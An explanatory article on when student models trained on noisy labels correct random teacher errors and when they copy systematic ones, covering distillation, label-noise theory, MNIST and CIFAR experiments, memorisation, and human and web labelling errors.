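# Random and systematic teacher errors: when student models correct them and when they copy them

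## Teachers, students and two kinds of error

In supervised machine learning, a program, or *model*, learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an item (a photograph, a sentence, a chess position) with a *label*, the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. People then use the model on items that have no labels. The *teacher* is whatever supplies the labels, which may be paid annotators, doctors, an answer key or another model. The *student* is the model that trains on them.

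A student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) deliberately corrupted the labels of handwritten digits and got students that erred far less often than the labels did, "provided the teacher's errors are random". If the errors follow a pattern, a student can learn the pattern along with the task and then repeat the mistakes on items the teacher never labelled. *Correction* means that the student gives the right answer on new items that the teacher would label wrongly, and *copying* means that it gives the teacher's wrong answer.

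### Labels and distillation

A *hard label* names a single answer, such as "dog". A *soft label* gives a probability for every possible answer: 90% dog, 9% wolf, 1% teapot. Neural networks produce soft labels as a matter of course. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 become probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at temperature 1, but 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 5.

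Training a student to match a teacher model's outputs is called *distillation*. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name, and the temperature used to soften the teacher's probabilities, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued for training on these probabilities, called soft labels, because the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a network assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than "carrot". A hard label, which gives only the correct class, omits that difference.

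Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how much a student can learn from a teacher's soft labels. They left every 3 out of the student's training data. After they raised a single number, the student's bias towards the answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. A student can presumably learn a teacher's misconceptions in the same way, since a soft label reflects how the teacher generalises, well or badly.

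Some variants differ only in which model teaches which. In *self-distillation*, the teacher and student have the same architecture, and the student can still outperform the teacher. A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled item, and *self-training* means training a model on pseudo-labels from an earlier version of itself, often for several rounds. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a more capable student outperforms the less capable teacher that labelled its data.

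### Random to whom?

The terms "random" and "systematic" come from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's official vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the rest. Software developers tend to sort errors by cause instead. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, written for people who build programs that extract facts from medical records, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) call errors systematic when they share a cause, such as a term missing from the program's dictionary, and random when they have no common cause, as with novel misspellings. This distinction is useful to developers because one repair removes all the errors that share a cause.

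The important difference between teacher errors, for a student, is whether it can predict them from the item. A *random error* is a wrong label that the student cannot predict this way, while a *systematic error* follows a pattern in the items that the student can learn.

These definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose a teacher computes a cryptographic checksum of every message (a scrambled number determined entirely by the text) and gives the wrong label whenever the checksum ends in 0 or 1. Anyone who asks again about the same message gets the same wrong answer, and all the errors have one cause, so the metrologist and the developer would both call them systematic. But no ordinary student could find the rule, so for the student the errors are random. It also matters how much of each message the student sees. If a teacher errs on long messages and the student sees only the first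 fifty words of each, the student has no access to the pattern.

Patterson and colleagues put the inventions of language models in a third category, neither systematic nor random, because the model produces them independently of the source text. This category is unnecessary under the student-relative definition. A student that reads the documents can learn to predict the inventions if they cluster in long documents, but not if they depend on the wording of a prompt it never sees.

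### From scattered flips to a single false rule

Researchers call wrong labels in training data *label noise* and sort it by what the wrong label depends on. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits Frénay and Verleysen with the detailed taxonomy. Below, $x$ is the item, $y$ is its true class, $\tilde y$ is the label it received and $K$ is the number of classes.

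The least structured noise is uniform, or *symmetric*. Every label has the same chance $\delta$ of being wrong, and each of the $K-1$ wrong classes is equally likely, with probability $\delta/(K-1)$. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves that, with a suitable training objective, a student tolerates such noise for any $\delta$ below $1-1/K$.

Noise has more structure when it depends on the true class, for example when annotators mistake cats for dogs more often than for trucks. A table of probabilities $P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$ then describes the noise completely. A student trained on such labels can learn that cats are sometimes labeled "dog", but if it predicts the most likely class, it will still answer "cat" as long as most cats are labeled "cat".

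In *instance-dependent* noise, the chance of an error varies with the item itself, so the noise has to be described by $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created such noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast falls, a dog's fur and snout disappear and it starts to look like a black cat. Specks fill in the open top of a handwritten 4 until it resembles a 9. On some of the resulting data sets, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for learning from noisy labels, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable noise rates when the errors came from fallible annotators, so the error rate alone predicts rather little about how these methods will perform.

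A *coherent error* is the extreme case of systematic error, in which the teacher applies one false rule to every item. Each item's chance of a wrong label is then either 0 or 1.

### Two teachers, each wrong one time in five

Suppose a student model has to identify the complaints among 10,000 messages to a company, half of which are complaints. The set includes 2,000 messages of more than 300 words, and half of these are complaints too. Two teachers label the whole set, and each gets exactly 2,000 labels wrong. The careless teacher mislabels messages at random. The length teacher mislabels all the long messages and no others. By the usual measure, accuracy, the two teachers are equally good.

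The careless teacher gives the right label to about 80% of the messages in any group so alike that the student treats them as one case. A student that follows the majority label gets about 6% of groups of five wrong, and about 0.04% of groups of twenty-five. Across the whole set, the true rule matches 8,000 labels, and no pattern in the messages explains the other 2,000. A good learner therefore settles on the true rule and labels practically every new message correctly.

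In a neural network, this pooling happens during training, which adjusts the network after each small batch of items. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that the adjustments from randomly wrong labels tend to cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels reinforce one another.

However, students do not always correct random errors. A student that gives each new message the label of the single most similar training message will be wrong about 20% of the time, because it does not combine labels from several messages. A large network can also store a training message's wrong label without learning any pattern from it, which is called *memorisation*. It then reproduces all 10,000 training labels, but this does not make it more accurate on new messages.

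With the length teacher, the true rule again agrees with 8,000 of the 10,000 labels, but a rule that sorts short messages correctly and reverses the answer for long ones agrees with all of them. A good learner finds that second rule and then gets every new long message wrong. Ten million more messages labeled by the same teacher would only strengthen the evidence for it.

A simpler student might do better here. Suppose it can only add a score for complaint-like wording to a score for length, so it cannot represent a rule that reverses for long messages. The short messages influence the wording score more than the long ones do, the length score is zero, and the student sorts the long messages correctly because it could not learn the mistake. For students whose outputs depend linearly on their labels, Li and Cai divide a teacher's error exactly into a part that the student copies and a part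 that it filters out.

Nothing in the labels marks the reversal as a mistake. If long complaints belonged in the other class, a perfect teacher would have produced the same 10,000 labels. Li and Cai show this algebraically: adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from the teacher's error leaves every label unchanged. A capable student can correct the length teacher only by using something other than these labels, such as earlier training on other text or a strong tendency to learn simple rules.

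A pattern of errors can also be partial. If the length teacher mislabels only 40% of the long messages, at random, it produces 800 wrong labels. Most long messages still have the right label, so a good student that picks the most likely class corrects all the errors. At 60%, there are 1,200 wrong labels. Most long messages now have the wrong label, so the student gets every long message wrong. It mislabels 20% of new messages, although only 12% of its training labels were wrong. A student can thus do worse than its teacher without any fault in its learning, because it always gives the label that the teacher gives most often to that kind of message.

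### What averaging removes

The arithmetic behind these outcomes is older than machine learning. Suppose someone measures a true value $\theta$ a total of $n$ times, and measurement $i$ gives

$$x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $b$ is an offset that is the same every time, and $\varepsilon_i$ is scatter with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one measurement to the next. The average of the measurements misses the truth by $b + \bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average scatter. The square of that is $b^2 + 2b\bar\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon^2$. In expectation the middle term vanishes, because the scatter has mean zero. The last term becomes $\sigma^2/n$: the variance of a sum of $n$ independent scatters is $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. So

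$$\text{remaining squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

Averaging shrinks only the variance term, because independent scatters partly cancel while the average of $n$ copies of $b$ is still $b$. A kitchen scale that reads 3 grams heavy, with a scatter of 10 grams, has an expected squared error of 109 after one weighing, 10 after a hundred and 9.01 after ten thousand. Someone who knows the offset can subtract it, but the repeated weighings do not reveal it. The JCGM vocabulary defines measurement bias as the estimate of a systematic error.

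This derivation relies on the measurements' scatters being independent. If the scatters of any two measurements have correlation $\rho$, the variance term becomes $\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. For example, ten annotators who misread an instruction in the same way provide little more information than one on the items it affects.

$n$ has to count different items that the student treats as similar, each with its own separately drawn error. Guan and colleagues corrupted their labels once, before training began, so each digit image kept the same wrong label every time it was used. Repeated passes over one item therefore cannot average its error away.

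Classification tolerates more error than weighing does. If "complaint" is coded as 1 and "other" as 0, the careless teacher's labels for a group of complaints average 0.8 instead of 1, however large the group. A student that picks the most likely class still gets these complaints right, because it only needs the average to be above one half. The length teacher's labels for long complaints average exactly 0, so the student labels them "other".

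### Three benchmarks of success

A report that a student "beat its teacher" can mean that the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on, that it is more accurate than the teacher model on new items, or that it matches a student of the same design trained on correct labels. Li and Cai prove a similar distinction for students with several teachers, showing that beating the combined labels, beating the best single teacher and matching the student trained on correct labels do not imply one another.

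The labels a student trains on can be more or less accurate than its teacher if someone filters or alters them first. Suppose a teacher model is right on 80% of new items, and an experimenter keeps only its most confident labels, 95% of which are correct. A student that reaches 88% is more accurate than the teacher but less accurate than its labels. If the experimenter had instead scrambled the labels until only 60% were correct, a student at 75% would be more accurate than its labels but less accurate than the teacher.

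A student that learns from a teacher can outperform one trained only on correct labels. In the digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the large teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the correct hard labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting. Li and Cai give a toy example in which a student always halves its labels. It learns 0.5 from a correct label of 1, but learns the correct value of 1 from a teacher that wrongly answers 2.

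The benchmarks below for the two teachers of the 10,000 messages assume a good learner and teachers that would keep erring in the same way.

| | Careless teacher | Length teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the teacher on new messages | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the student on new messages | close to 100% | 80% |
| Does it match a correct-label student? | nearly, given enough messages | no |

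The condition "given enough messages" matters because noisy labels are worth less than correct ones. Guan and colleagues found that a noisy label's worth is roughly proportional to the information it carries about the truth. By that rule, a two-class label that is wrong 20% of the time is worth about 0.28 of a correct one, so the careless teacher's 10,000 labels are worth about 2,800 correct labels. On an easy task, the difference would be barely noticeable.

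All of these comparisons need test items whose true answers come from a source other than the teacher. If the length teacher also labels the test set, a student that copied its rule scores 100%, while a student that sorts every message correctly scores 80%.

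## Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

The careless teacher in the 10,000-message example was wrong one time in five. Guan and colleagues tested much worse teachers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They changed each label with a fixed probability to one of the nine wrong digits. Their student was a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image. They trained it on 50,000 of the training images and used the other 10,000 to choose settings such as the size of each training step.

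A student network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of the test digits. It misread 2.29% when the teacher got half of the labels wrong, and 8.23% when the teacher got 80% wrong. The student's error rate rose sharply as the teacher's labels got closer to pure chance.

### Diluting the correct labels

Corrupting a label in a fixed dataset both adds a wrong label and removes a correct one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated these effects by keeping all the correctly labelled images and adding $\alpha$ randomly labelled images for each one. They drew the random labels from all the classes, so a few were correct by chance. On MNIST with $\alpha = 100$, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random.

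With 100 random labels for every clean one, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of the MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, a 101-layer network reached about 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels per clean one had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the images. Simpler networks were less accurate. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% on MNIST at 100 to 1.

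Rolnick and colleagues reused the clean images, so the same picture appeared once with its correct label and many times with random labels. This might have made the task easier in two ways. The student could pick the most common label for each picture, although the margin would be small, with the true digit expected about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times. The student also could not memorise the wrong labels, because no network can give the same picture several different answers. As a control, the researchers took 2,500 clean labels and attached the random labels either to reused pictures or to fresh ones, and the results were essentially identical. However, MNIST only has enough fresh pictures for about 23 random labels per clean one, so the control did not test the most extreme ratios.

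The student needed more clean labels as the noise rose. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$, or training sets of 22,000 and 510,000 images. Past the critical amount, extra data made little difference.

The effect of random labels also depended on which pictures carried them. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much. Randomly labeled pictures of pure static did no noticeable harm. Presumably a wrong label mainly affects how the model classifies similar pictures, and no test photograph resembles static.

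Real labelling errors are seldom spread evenly over the classes, so the researchers also tested noise that favoured particular false labels. They fixed $\alpha$ at 20 on MNIST and made one false label for each digit increasingly common, until it was as frequent as the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two frequencies were nearly equal. It made little difference whether the favoured false label was a digit that networks easily confuse with the true one.

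All of this noise depended at most on the digit's class, never on the particular image. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a teacher that misreads only slanted 7s, or an adversary who chooses errors to do damage, as Rolnick and colleagues point out.

### The most frequent label

Both sets of results follow from one condition. Take a group of items so alike that the student has to give them all the same answer, and let $q_k$ be the share of their labels that name class $k$. A student that answers $k$ agrees with a share $q_k$ of the labels, so the answer that fits the labels best is the most frequent one. That answer is correct if, for every false class $k$,

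$$P(\tilde y = y \mid x) > P(\tilde y = k \mid x).$$

The true label needs a lead over each false label separately. It does not need a majority.

In the experiment with 80% wrong labels, the true digit gets 20% of the labels and each of the nine false digits gets 8.9%. Among 1,000 similar images of a 7, about 200 are labeled "7" and about 89 are labeled "1", and random variation almost never makes "1" as common as "7". With only ten similar images, the expected counts are 2 and 0.9, so "1" often appears at least as many times as "7" by chance.

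Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that the condition is exact when every item has one unambiguous class, even if the noise varies from item to item. For symmetric noise across $K$ classes, the condition holds up to an error rate of $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

Wrong labels outnumber correct ones at a much lower error rate when the errors are concentrated on one class. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every wrong label naming the next class, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a "4". The limit on the share of wrong labels the networks could tolerate then dropped from 90% to 50%. If a teacher made this kind of error on 80% of the digits, a good student would get nearly every digit wrong, whereas the student in the earlier experiment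 got 92% right at the same error rate.

The average error rate can also be misleading when the noise varies between items, as it did with the teacher that mislabelled 60% of the long messages. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives a two-class example in which 49.2% of all labels are wrong, but one item, which makes up a tenth of the data, is mislabelled 60% of the time. A student that fits the labels as well as possible gets that item wrong.

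Ambiguous items are more fragile. Suppose a smudged digit is a 1 with probability 55% and a 7 with probability 45%, and the teacher turns one 1 in five into a "7" but never errs on a 7. The label then reads "7" with probability 56%, and the student prefers the less likely digit. Symmetric noise cannot do this. If $p_k$ is the probability that the item really belongs to class $k$ and $\delta$ is the error rate, then

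$$q_k = \frac{\delta}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{K\delta}{K-1}\right)p_k .$$

When $\delta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the bracket is positive, so $q_k$ rises with $p_k$ and the classes keep their order. Zhu and colleagues prove that symmetric noise is the only noise that leaves the best answer unchanged for every mix of probabilities.

They also give a lower bound on the added error when the condition fails. If the noisy labels point to the wrong class for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the items, no method that has only those labels can guarantee an added error below $\epsilon(K-1)/K$, however much data it has. Guessing at random among the $K$ classes on those items would give the same error. An ordinary student doesn't know which items they are, so its added error can be as high as $\epsilon$. This fraction may be small even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most 4%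 for one set of human annotations in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

### What a noisy label is worth

The condition concerns a student with unlimited data. A student with 50,000 images also needs the lead to be visible in them. As with the careless teacher, a label's worth is roughly proportional to its *mutual information* with the truth, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the true class. With ten equally common digits, a correct label removes all of the uncertainty, which is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. A label that is right 20% of the time carries

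$$3.32 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{9} \approx 0.064 \text{ bits},$$

so about 52 such labels are worth one clean label. Guan and colleagues predicted from this that 60,000 of the noisy labels would be worth 1,148 clean ones. In practice they needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results, so the prediction was a little generous to the noisy labels, but not by much.

The same formula gives the price at other noise levels:

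| Labels wrong | Share of the true label | Share of each false label | Noisy labels per clean one | Worth of 50,000 noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 4.5 | about 11,000 clean |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 52 | about 960 clean |
| 89% | 11% | 9.9% | about 4,300 | about 12 clean |

The last row suggests why the digit network collapsed near the limit. When 89% of labels are wrong, the true label is still the most frequent, so a network could learn the digits given unlimited data. But at that error rate, the labels on 50,000 images contain about as much information as a dozen clean ones, roughly one per digit.

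Mutual information also accounts for the amounts of clean data in the dilution experiments. When the true label is only slightly more common than chance, the information per label shrinks with the square of its advantage, and this advantage is proportional to $1/(1+\alpha)$. A set with $n$ clean labels has $n(1+\alpha)$ labels in all, so its total information is roughly proportional to

$$n(1+\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2} = \frac{n}{1+\alpha}.$$

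To keep the total constant, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1+\alpha$, which means by a factor of 4.6 between $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = 50$. Rolnick and colleagues found a factor of 5 and describe the growth as slightly faster than linear.

For two classes there is an older result, which gives a guarantee. Angluin and Laird considered a learner that has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$, below one half. Suppose a rule is wrong on a fraction $d$ of the items. It disagrees with the label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule right and the label wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

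$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees at the rate $\eta$. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the items disagrees more often, by $\epsilon(1-2\eta)$. Random flips therefore shrink the gap between the good rule and the bad one by the factor $1-2\eta$ but never reverse it. The sampling error of a measured proportion falls with the square root of the number of examples, so to see a gap that is half as wide the learner needs four times as many. The number of examples that suffices is therefore proportional to

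$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

This factor, the number of examples needed relative to clean labels, is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. A calculation based on mutual information gives somewhat higher factors (3.6, 34 and about 3,500), which also rise steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. Angluin and Laird's guarantee concerns the information in the examples, not computing time. They show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable even for very simple families of rules.

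### Memorisation and early stopping

So far the student has pooled the labels of similar items, but a large network can also memorise each label individually. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit an entire training set whose labels are random. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes a method for training on noisy labels, Arpit and colleagues found in the same year that networks usually learn simple patterns shared by many items first, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns.

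Sheng Liu and colleagues described in 2020 how correctly labelled items dominate the gradients, the signals that determine how each step changes the network, early in training. Once the network fits those items, they contribute little to the gradients, and the wrongly labelled items dominate instead. Two common remedies rely on this order. *Early stopping* ends training before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Other methods keep only the items with a small *loss*, the mismatch between the network's output and the label, on the assumption that their labels are probably correct. Neither remedy protects much against errors that follow a simple pattern, because the network can learn that pattern early too, and the wrong labels then also have a small loss.

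Later theory supports parts of this account, under restrictive assumptions. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data in which every item combines a signal related to its class with irrelevant noise. The network first fits all the correctly labelled items but not the mislabelled ones. It then uses the irrelevant noise to memorise the wrong labels, and gets worse on new items. In 2020, Li and colleagues proved a guarantee for early stopping in networks with one hidden layer, but it holds only up to an error rate of $1/(4(K-1))$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes this is 2.8%, far below the 80% that the digit network withstood.

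Priebe and colleagues prove that, for $K$ classes, networks can tolerate symmetric noise up to $(K-1)/K$ with no special remedy. Their proof assumes that the network is *consistent*, meaning that its estimated probabilities approach the actual label frequencies as the data grow without limit. Networks with more parameters than training items can satisfy this, given a suitable starting point, step size and number of steps. The theorem doesn't establish what happens to a particular network that has memorised 50,000 labels.

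Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on the usual advice to stop training early. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), the training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling new cats from new dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, and hardly deteriorated afterwards. The networks behaved the same way when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, so the result does not depend on cars looking different enough from cats to be memorised without disturbing anything else.

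They could reproduce this mathematically in a simpler learner, a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new item from its similarity to each training item. Their similarity measure has a linear part, with strength $\mu_1$, that learns the shared rule, and a remainder, with strength $\mu_\star$, that makes it possible to fit individual labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

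$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The formula does not include the amount of data. Its right-hand side falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, so early stopping helps more learners when there is more noise. In one of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's examples, the learner should train to the end if at most about 26% of the labels are random, and stop early if more are. The result assumes a linear true rule and inputs without special structure, and they do not explain why deep networks behave similarly.

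Even when a network gains nothing from stopping training early, memorising wrong labels can leave it less accurate than it would have been with clean labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR images and found that its accuracy fell as the label noise increased. Accuracy stayed almost flat when they instead took a network that had learned to represent images without the noisy labels and fitted only a linear classifier to its output. The linear classifier has far less room to store individual errors.

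Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks processed the whole training set at every step instead of a small batch, and they fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST did the same. Liu and Lu's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one under this kind of training.

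Liu and Lu also examined the weights of networks that were trained with 80% wrong labels and answered new sums poorly. In this task, the weights of a network that has learned the rule form regular waves. When they kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit, the network answered new sums almost perfectly. The original network had learned addition, but what it had stored to reproduce the wrong labels interfered with its answers.

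## Labels from doctors, web searches and language models

In the digit experiments, a program assigned the wrong labels without using the image. Doctors and crowd workers label what they see, and they make more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones. Their errors are partly predictable from the item, so they fall between random and systematic. A student model can correct these errors on items where the right label is still the most common, but it learns the mistake where a wrong label is more common.

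### A second look at the same eye

Guan and colleagues also studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded a photograph again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time.

A doctor's own inconsistency lowers both figures, but lasting differences between doctors lower only the first, so the gap is a measure of those differences. Let $p_k$ be the probability that one doctor gives a certain photograph grade $k$, and $r_k$ the same probability for a colleague. If every look is independent, the first doctor repeats a grade with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, the colleague does so with probability $\sum_k r_k^2$, and the two agree with each other with probability $\sum_k p_k r_k$. Their average self-agreement minus their mutual agreement is

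$$\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k^2 + r_k^2) - \sum_k p_k r_k = \tfrac12 \sum_k (p_k - r_k)^2 .$$

Averaged over doctors and photographs, this comes to $0.707 - 0.554 = 0.153$. It would be zero if all doctors had the same probabilities for every photograph, so part of the disagreement is scatter and part is personal. For example, one doctor may habitually call a borderline eye "mild" where another calls it "moderate". The calculation probably overstates the personal part, because a doctor who remembers a photograph will repeat the old grade more often than one who grades it afresh. Neither figure reflects mistakes that all doctors share, because doctors who all overlook the same faint lesion still agree with each other.

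Whether a doctor's personal leaning counts as random error depends on the student's inputs. If the only input is the photograph, the student has no information about whether a strict or a lenient doctor graded it. The leanings then act as random scatter and mostly average out, provided that photographs are assigned to doctors more or less at random. A student that is also given the identity of each grader can learn the leanings.

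Guan and colleagues built a student of the second kind. They had 126,522 training photographs, and their baseline network learned to predict each photograph's average grade. The new network had 31 sets of outputs on a shared body. Thirty of them each learned to predict one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last represented the remaining doctors. For a new photograph, the network averaged all 31 predictions. Three retina specialists supplied the true answers for 3,547 test photographs by discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus, and their grades were not used in training.

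The baseline network gave the wrong grade to 23.83% of the test photographs, and the network that predicted each doctor's grade separately gave the wrong grade to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give each simulated doctor reduced the error to 20.58%, about 115 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Letting the weights change from one photograph to the next gave no further improvement. An older method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and trains on the most likely true grade, had an error of 23.74%, hardly better than the baseline. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from predicting the doctors individually rather than from cleaner labels.

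### Crowd workers and small photographs

Researchers can check doctors' grades only against other doctors' grades. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used images that already had labels, the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label each photograph again, with three workers per photograph. Measured against the original labels, the three resulting sets of labels were wrong on 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% of the photographs, and at least one of the three workers was wrong on 40.2%.

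At these rates, all three workers would have been right on $0.828 \times 0.819 \times 0.824$, or 55.8%, of the photographs if they had erred independently and every photograph had carried the same risk. They were right on 59.8%, so the errors must have clustered on some photographs. Clustering makes voting less useful. A majority vote of the three left 9.0% of the labels wrong, compared with about 6% if the errors had been independent and spread evenly over photographs and wrong classes. All three workers chose the same wrong label on roughly 240 photographs, where even spreading would have produced three or four such cases. Some of these may be mistakes in CIFAR-10 itself.

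Wei and colleagues tested statistically whether the class could account for the pattern of errors, and concluded that it could not. The test matters because the arithmetic above doesn't prove on its own that errors depend on the individual photograph. Some classes might be harder than others, and workers did confuse trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs.

Wei and colleagues also had workers label CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with one worker per photograph. Of these labels, 40.2% were wrong. Symmetric noise at that rate would be harmless to a student with enough data, because the true label would have a share of 59.8% and each of the 99 false ones a share of 0.4%. The workers' errors were much more concentrated. In most classes, the wrong labels came mainly from fewer than four other classes, and about 20% of the snakes and worms were mistaken for each other. The set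 has 500 photographs of streetcars and 500 of men, but workers used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times and "man" at least 750 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. A student that treated all streetcars alike would therefore learn to call them something else, even though the overall error rate is far below the 99% that such a student could tolerate under symmetric noise. Wei and colleagues report that methods perform consistently differently on human and synthetic noise, and describe human noise as a new challenge for existing methods.

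### Pictures from a search engine

Many image collections get their labels from a program that searches the web for a class name and files the results under that name. The error rate of such a collection is usually unknown. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built collections whose error rate they could set. They collected 212,588 pictures through Google's image search for two existing data sets, one with 100 classes of everyday objects and one with 196 models of car. Three to five people checked whether each picture matched its label. The researchers kept the mislabelled pictures, about 54,400 for the objects and 12,600 for the cars, and used them to replace between 5% and 80% of the correct training images. For comparison, they made versions with symmetric label flips at the same rates.

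According to Jiang and colleagues, mislabeled web pictures differ from pictures with flipped labels in three ways. They look more like the class they are labeled as, the error depends on the individual picture, and they often show something outside all the classes in the data set.

The first and last of these probably have opposite effects. A close resemblance makes a wrong picture hard for the student to recognise as wrong. But a mislabelled picture of something outside all the classes doesn't count against any right answer, whereas a flipped label on a picture of a dog counts against "dog". In the dilution experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, randomly labelled photographs from foreign classes did only about half as much damage as randomly labelled photographs from the task itself. So two data sets with 40% wrong labels can harm a student by very different amounts, and web noise is not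 necessarily the more harmful kind.

Web noise is also difficult to study in experiments. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that data sets built from web pictures change the images along with the labels. If a student does better or worse, either change could be responsible.

### Where the errors lie

Oyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data. They scattered points from up to ten overlapping classes on a plane, with 100 training points per class, so they knew exactly how likely each point was to belong to each class. They then varied which points had their labels flipped while keeping the share of flipped labels the same. When the flips were uniform, a small neural network stayed accurate until the share of wrong labels was close to the theoretical limit, which is 90% for ten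 classes. When the flips fell mainly on the points farthest from any boundary between classes, the network's accuracy dropped significantly with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

A network turns each item into a list of numbers, its *features*, and gives similar answers to items with similar features. If wrong labels are scattered among correctly labelled neighbours in this space, the network learns the correct label because it is in the majority. If the wrong labels are clustered, they are the majority in that area. Near a boundary between classes, such a cluster shifts the boundary slightly, affecting only points that were already nearly ambiguous. Deep inside a class, the network draws a new boundary around the errors and misclassifies everything within it.

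When a teacher's errors are concentrated, a student can get more items wrong than the teacher does, as with the teacher that mislabelled 60% of the long messages. With two classes, a teacher with a total error rate of $\epsilon$ can mislead the student on up to almost $2\epsilon$ of all items, because mislabelling just over half of a region is enough to make the student get the whole region wrong.

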